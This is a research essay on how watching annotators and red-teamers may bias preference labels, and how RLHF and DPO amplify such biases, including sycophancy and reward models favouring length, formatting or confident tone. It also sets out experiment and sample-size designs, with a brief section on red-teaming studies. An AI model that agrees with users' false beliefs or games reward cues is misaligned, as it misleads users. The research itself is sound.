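Training a language model on a reward model's scores usually includes a penalty, with strength λ, for moving far from the starting model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that if training reaches its ideal result, raising one answer's score by Δr relative to another's multiplies its odds against that other answer by exp(Δr/λ). With λ = 1, an increase of 0.12 would turn even odds into 53 to 47, the same split as in the labels. The odds would become 77 to 23 with λ = 0.1 and about 92 to 8 with λ = 0.05.

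Even a pure change of scale can therefore do some harm. Multiplying every score by 1.5 has the same effect as reducing λ by a third, so the language model would move further from its starting point, towards both better answers and confident bad ones. A developer can undo this by making the penalty 1.5 times as strong, but changing the penalty's strength can't restore the balance between quality and tone once that balance has changed.

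Ferrara and colleagues measured this kind of amplification with a bias they planted. They ended each answer with a signature and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured certain kinds of name by about one point. Between otherwise equal answers, these annotators would choose a woman's name roughly 70% of the time. The starting model signed with women's and men's names about equally often. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. After training, the model gave women's names a probability of 96%.

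Results with real annotators were less uniform. In MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 annotators, people favoured much longer answers and formatted answers by roughly one point each. DPO made a small language model's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words). But the share of formatted answers rose only from 58% to 62%, which was within the variation between training runs. The size of a bias in the labels is therefore a poor guide to its size in the trained model. Some of the preference for length may also be sound judgment, since longer answers are sometimes better.

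Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training amplifies one bias, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can give agreement a higher score. If annotators' log-odds on those comparisons favour agreement on average, and the Bradley–Terry formula fits their choices, agreeing answers get higher average scores. Light training then makes the model more sycophantic. If the average favours correction, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

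Annotators could prefer agreement in most comparisons without the trained model agreeing more often, because a few strong rejections could outweigh many mild preferences. The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed with a false belief only 2% of the time, gentle training changes its behaviour less than a tenth as much as if it agreed half the time.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where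 agreeing responses had scored higher and decreased on the others.

The same reasoning applies to an observer who makes annotators favour confident answers. Training would do the most damage on questions where annotators would otherwise only slightly prefer accurate, cautious answers, because a small bias could make training move the model towards confident answers instead. Where the preference for caution was strong, the bias would only slow the model's improvement. However, the theory assumes unlimited labels and ideal training, and under strong optimisation a few answers with extreme scores can matter more than the average.

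### Finding the cause afterwards

If a trained model tended to give confident or padded answers, that would be weak evidence that observers had influenced the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that labels come without reasons, so a reward model can reproduce a bad tendency without showing where it came from.

Reward models can also rely on surface cues that annotators don't reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of 0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices. Later corrections can hide a bias that did come from annotators. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model scored wordy answers higher, while newer ones could overcorrect and penalise them.

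Correcting a model's reliance on one cue may increase its reliance on another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models typically rely on several related cues at once, and a correction for length is most likely to interact with flattery and expressed confidence. Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar substitution when they applied an existing length correction at its published strength. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with formatting rose to 70%, above the level under ordinary DPO. If watched annotators had favoured long, confident answers, a developer who noticed and penalised only the length could end up with a model that gives short, overconfident answers.

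## How to test for observer effects and run sessions meanwhile

Researchers can seldom tell from a trained model's faults whether observers caused them, so they have to test for observer effects during labelling. This means randomly assigning annotators to watched or unwatched sessions and giving everyone the same comparisons. Usability researchers have already run small experiments of this kind.

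In *The influence of laboratory set-up in usability tests*, Sonderegger and Sauer (2009) had 60 people do an easy task and a hard one on a simulated mobile phone. People with a facilitator and two silent observers in the room showed physiological stress and did worse on some measures. In *Effects of Perceived Prototype Fidelity in Usability Testing under Different Conditions*, Uebelbacher, Sonderegger and Sauer (2013) repeated the comparison with 80 people who looked up tourist information on a phone. Heart rate rose by 5.4 beats a minute when people were observed and by 1.6 when they were alone, but observers had no reliable effect on how many tasks people completed.

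On the hard tasks, people completed about 65% alone and 61% in front of observers. On the easy tasks, they completed 96% alone and 97% in front of observers. Zajonc's rule predicts this pattern, but the margin of error on the hard tasks was about 15 points either way. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect that a developer would care about.

### Four kinds of session

An experiment on annotators should separate the presence of another person from the prospect of being judged. Four conditions are enough:

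| | Nobody will score this session | Somebody will score this session |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody present | Unobserved | Announced later check |
| Observer present | Companion who cannot see the screen | Judge who watches the screen |

The companion does unrelated work and has no say over pay. The judge watches silently, then scores the labels by the same criteria as the later reviewer. Comparing the rows shows the effect of presence, and comparing the columns shows the effect of evaluation. Unlike the later reviewer, the judge also sees how the annotator works, so the judge's effect may be larger than the effects of presence and evaluation combined.

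Even the "unobserved" annotators may feel watched by the software. Uebelbacher and colleagues left people alone with a camera in the corner and a program recording the screen of the phone they were using. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their feeling of being observed at 27, compared with 37 for people who had observers in the room. Researchers should ask annotators the same question after every session. If the answers hardly differ between conditions, a null result is only weak evidence that observers have no effect. Adding a condition with neither an observer nor recording could isolate the effect of recording. *The Audience Effect* describes an experiment that included such a condition, in which people solved Sudoku puzzles with no observation, a human observer, sensors or both.

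Everything else, including the interface, should stay the same. In an experiment described in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), the share of offensive-language labels ranged from 52% to 59% across five designs of the same task. A difference that large could hide or mimic an observer effect. Pay should not depend on the check. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), bonuses for top performers made no meaningful difference on an objective annotation task, but a check that threatens someone's income might.

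The experiment also needs many observers, each assigned at random to a few annotators, so that no one person's manner decides the result.

### Choosing and scoring the comparisons

Researchers should decide which comparisons are hard before the experiment starts, using a pretest on annotators who will not take part in it. If they instead labeled items hard because the unobserved group often got them wrong, they would be selecting partly for that group's chance errors. The other groups would not share those errors, so observation would appear to help on hard items even if it had no effect.

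The right answers should come from specialists who have access to references and independently reach the same answers. The most useful hard items are the ones these specialists agree on but many annotators get wrong in a pretest. Giving a random half of the annotators a reference source would also test Harkins's claim that evaluation helps people who can find out the right answer.

Each annotator should label some items twice, because researchers can't tell from a single label whether an error is a one-off or reflects a lack of knowledge. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies and situational noise, which varies from one session to the next. If an annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another, the inconsistency is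 situational noise. An annotator who gets a medical claim wrong both times probably lacks the knowledge.

Other items should set quality against a surface cue, such as a confident tone. Researchers can write a plain and a confident version of both a correct answer and a flawed one, then pair the four texts so that the confident tone falls on the better answer, the worse one, both or neither. A logistic regression within each condition estimates how much weight annotators give to quality and to tone. Comparing the ratio of the two weights across conditions shows whether observation changed the balance between them, the kind of change that would bias a reward model.

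A small study can detect this change. In the earlier example, a plain answer with a one-point lead in quality won 55% of comparisons without an observer and 45% with one. About 390 independent labels in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The main outcome should be accuracy on items with known answers, followed by the ratio of weights. Researchers can also record how often annotators make the same choice when an item is repeated, how far their ratings are from the middle of the scale and how long they take. They should commit to this order in advance, because with so many outcomes and conditions, some difference will probably appear by chance.

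Measuring how far annotators drift towards an observer's opinion requires an extra group in the experiment. Half of the judges in this group would mention beforehand that they like cautious answers, and the other half that they like direct ones. Any difference between the two halves in how often annotators choose the cautious answer would show the effect of the stated opinion. Judges outside this group should not share their opinions, because the experiment could not then separate the effect of being judged from the effect of knowing what the judge wants.

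### How many annotators

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, this takes

people per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments*, gives the conversion from the share of variance explained, v, which is d = 2√(v / (1 − v)). Bond and Titus's range of 0.3% to 3% therefore corresponds to a d of 0.11 to 0.35. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 1,300 people per group, and detecting the larger one takes 127.

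These numbers are for a single effect, such as harm on hard items. The hypothesis about difficulty also requires showing that the effect differs between easy and hard items. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, explains that if an effect disappears in the second condition, showing this takes twice as many people per cell as detecting the effect did. If it only shrinks by 70%, showing that takes four times as many. For any pair of effects,

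people per cell ≈ 31.4 / (d on easy items − d on hard items)²

If observers helped on easy items as much as they hurt on hard ones, the difference would be twice as large, and 64 people per cell would be enough to detect it. But the gain in accuracy on easy tasks is the weakest of Bond and Titus's results, so it is safer to plan for no gain. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives a more pessimistic rule for a difference half as large as the average effect, which would apply if observers lowered accuracy by three points on easy items and five on hard ones.

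Having each annotator work in more than one condition reduces the number of people. Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives the formula for comparing two conditions:

people needed within = people needed between × (1 − ρ) / 2

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. The formula divides by two because each person supplies two scores, and the correlation helps because stable differences between people cancel out. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 and an observer who affects only hard items.

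| Design | Total people, effect of 0.3% | Total people, effect of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Hard items only, watched or unwatched | 2,600 | 254 |
| Easy or hard items, watched or unwatched, one combination per person | 10,400 | 1,016 |
| Everyone does easy and hard items, either watched or unwatched | 2,600 | 254 |
| Everyone does all four combinations | 1,300 | 127 |

The last design needs the fewest people, but the effect of being watched may carry over into the next session, as it seems to have done among the Irish schoolchildren. The third design is better because it avoids this problem. Its four kinds of session cross presence with evaluation, so about 64 annotators in each would be enough to detect an effect of the larger size for both factors, provided the two effects simply add up. Comparing each observed condition separately with the unobserved one, using a stricter threshold to allow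 for three tests, would take about 170 annotators per condition, or 680 in all.

Asking each annotator for more labels also helps, up to a point. Suppose observation lowers accuracy on hard items from 65% to 60%, and annotators' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of eight points. (Both figures are invented.)

| Hard items per annotator | Annotators per group | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
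| 1 | 1,468 | 1,468 |
| 5 | 326 | 1,630 |
| 10 | 183 | 1,830 |
| 20 | 112 | 2,240 |
| 40 | 76 | 3,040 |
| 100 | 55 | 5,500 |

The experiment would need at least 41 people per group however many items each annotator did, because some annotators really are better than others. CISA's *Sample size* (2026) found in simulations that the gains from repeated measurements levelled off after six or seven repeats. Here the gains continue for longer because two labels from the same annotator are only weakly correlated. CISA also warns that long sessions tire people, which makes later measurements hard to compare with earlier ones. Twenty hard and twenty easy items per annotator seem a reasonable compromise.

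The reductions in this table do not apply to the figures of 127 and 1,300. Many audience experiments already averaged over several trials, as Zajonc and Sales did over 124, so Bond and Titus's effect sizes partly include the benefit of averaging.

A small pilot can test the procedure, but it is too small to estimate the effect size reliably. Brysbaert cites studies comparing the vocabulary of older and younger adults, where results from samples of about 20 people ranged from a large advantage for the young to a huge one for the old. Nor would a non-significant result show that observers are harmless. By Brysbaert's figures, showing that an effect lies within 0.2 standard deviations of zero takes 430 people per group.

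### A version for red teaming

The same four conditions would work for red teaming, with a system that people break easily and one that resists most attacks replacing the easy and hard items. Each person should have the same amount of time with the same version of each system. Because reviewers often disagreed in Anthropic's study, at least three should rate each attempt for success and severity, without knowing the condition or the red-teamer's own rating.

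Variety is harder to score fairly, because somebody who makes 40 attempts will usually use more methods than somebody who makes 10. Researchers could count the distinct methods in each person's first 10 attempts and note which methods nobody else tried. To find attacks that participants held back, researchers could end every session with 15 private minutes and an anonymous form for any other attacks they thought of. If watched red-teamers tried new kinds of attack once the observer had left, that would be the most direct evidence yet that observers narrow the range of attacks people try.

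Small studies cannot answer this question. With 20 participants split into two groups, an experiment has 80% power only for effects of at least about 1.25 standard deviations, more than twice the difference in the whiteboard experiment. Detecting even an effect as large as the whiteboard one would take about 50 people per group.

Researchers often want red-teamers to explain their thinking, but the whiteboard experiment combined explaining with being watched, so it can't separate the two effects. A study could separate them by having some people work silently alone, some talk to a recorder alone, some work silently in front of an observer, and some talk in front of one. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive* (2011) pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), while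 having to describe or explain one's thoughts improved performance. All forms of talking tended to slow people down, so under a tight time limit, people who talk could fail only because they ran out of time.

That result makes talking a less likely cause of the whiteboard students' trouble, though they had a deadline and a listener. It also means an experiment should use only one of "say whatever you are thinking" and "explain why you chose that", because they are different instructions.

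### What existing logs could show

A company that already has supervisors could run much of this experiment at little cost by randomly choosing which sessions they join. It could then use its ordinary log to compare observed and unobserved sessions fairly, as long as the log recorded who watched, for how long, whether they could see the screen and whether they spoke.

Without random assignment, a log is harder to interpret. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify the annotator, but usually lack records of workload, breaks and who received which tasks. If a log did show which sessions were observed, the best comparison would be between the same annotator's watched and unwatched sessions, on items of similar difficulty. This removes stable differences between people, including the tendency of careful workers to choose monitored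 projects.

Learning can still affect the results. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled attempts at social influence became faster and more confident as they worked. Suppose accuracy on hidden test items rises from 78% to 82% after a company starts watching one project, and from 77% to 80% on an unwatched project over the same period. Only one percentage point of the four-point increase could then be due to observation.

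Even that point is doubtful if something else changed in March. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden shifts in labels around events such as new guidelines or a new model version. But a company may well introduce monitoring on the same day as new guidelines, and then no analysis of the log can separate their effects. Supervisors also join sessions because something is going wrong, which makes observation look harmful. Accidental gaps in observation are more informative, because when a supervisor is ill for a week or the screen recorder fails, the annotators' work otherwise goes on much as before.

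### Running sessions in the meantime

Organisers have to decide now whether to let observers in, and there are some strong reasons for supervision. Coders and crowd workers were mostly more accurate when they knew about checks on their work. Red-teamers may need someone at hand when the material is distressing. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter describe the psychological harm from violent and hateful content as well documented, and note that labellers often lack mental health support. Observers can also stop a session if the AI system does something dangerous. Each of these benefits is worth keeping even though observers may slightly reduce accuracy on hard items.

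However, much of the benefit doesn't require anyone to watch the annotator. A counsellor can be available by message and check in between tasks without seeing the screen or scoring the work. A safety engineer can monitor what the AI system does without commenting on the red-teamer's choices. Above all, the person who offers support should not also decide on pay.

Concealing observers' opinions is the measure with the strongest evidence relative to its drawbacks. People drift towards the views of an audience when they know those views, and the simplest protection is to keep observers from knowing which model wrote which answer. Observers can still answer questions about the guidelines, preferably in writing before work begins, so that everybody gets the same reply. The drawback is that annotators wait longer for help with awkward cases, where they most want guidance.

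Moving observers out of the room is also sensible, though there is better evidence that it improves comfort than accuracy. Uebelbacher and colleagues recommend it for anyone not directly involved in running the test, because observers caused stress even where performance didn't suffer. Watching a recording later avoids live observation altogether, but the viewer can't ask questions as they arise. Behroozi and colleagues suggest that viewers attach questions to points in the video for the person to answer afterwards. That takes more of everyone's time, and answers given a day later may be rationalisations. Recordings also need limits on who can see them and for how long.

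New annotators should practise before anyone watches them. The 2026 course by Eckman and colleagues recommends that annotators pass a set of items with known answers before they start. Practice should protect their accuracy under observation, though the evidence comes from arithmetic and golf tasks. Practice adds paid hours, and without feedback it could also strengthen bad habits, such as choosing the longer answer. Showing red-teamers too many worked examples might narrow the range of attacks they try before anyone observes them.

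Hidden test items show how accurate annotators are on an ordinary day, which announced checks cannot do. Annotators can consent to them at the start if they are told that some items have known answers, but not which ones. This avoids the deception of the 1970s experiments, but it may not make annotators more careful, since a general warning of random checks did not clearly help Taplin and Reid's coders. Collecting process data such as mouse movements needs a stronger justification. Eckman and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that it raises further concerns about privacy and ethics.

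The easiest measure is to record whether anyone was watching each session. This adds one field per session, needs no new surveillance, and would let a developer check later whether labels from watched sessions differ from the rest. Annotators should be able to see the entry, since it describes their own working conditions.

The best combination of these measures depends on the work. For routine comparisons with checkable answers, test items and quick feedback help more than privacy. For hard comparisons that annotators cannot check, a silent supervisor adds little, and the money is probably better spent on a second independent label or a specialist's opinion. A red-teaming session could have one part with support for distressing topics and a private part for odd ideas. Varying the order would help the organisers tell whether the private part produces anything new.
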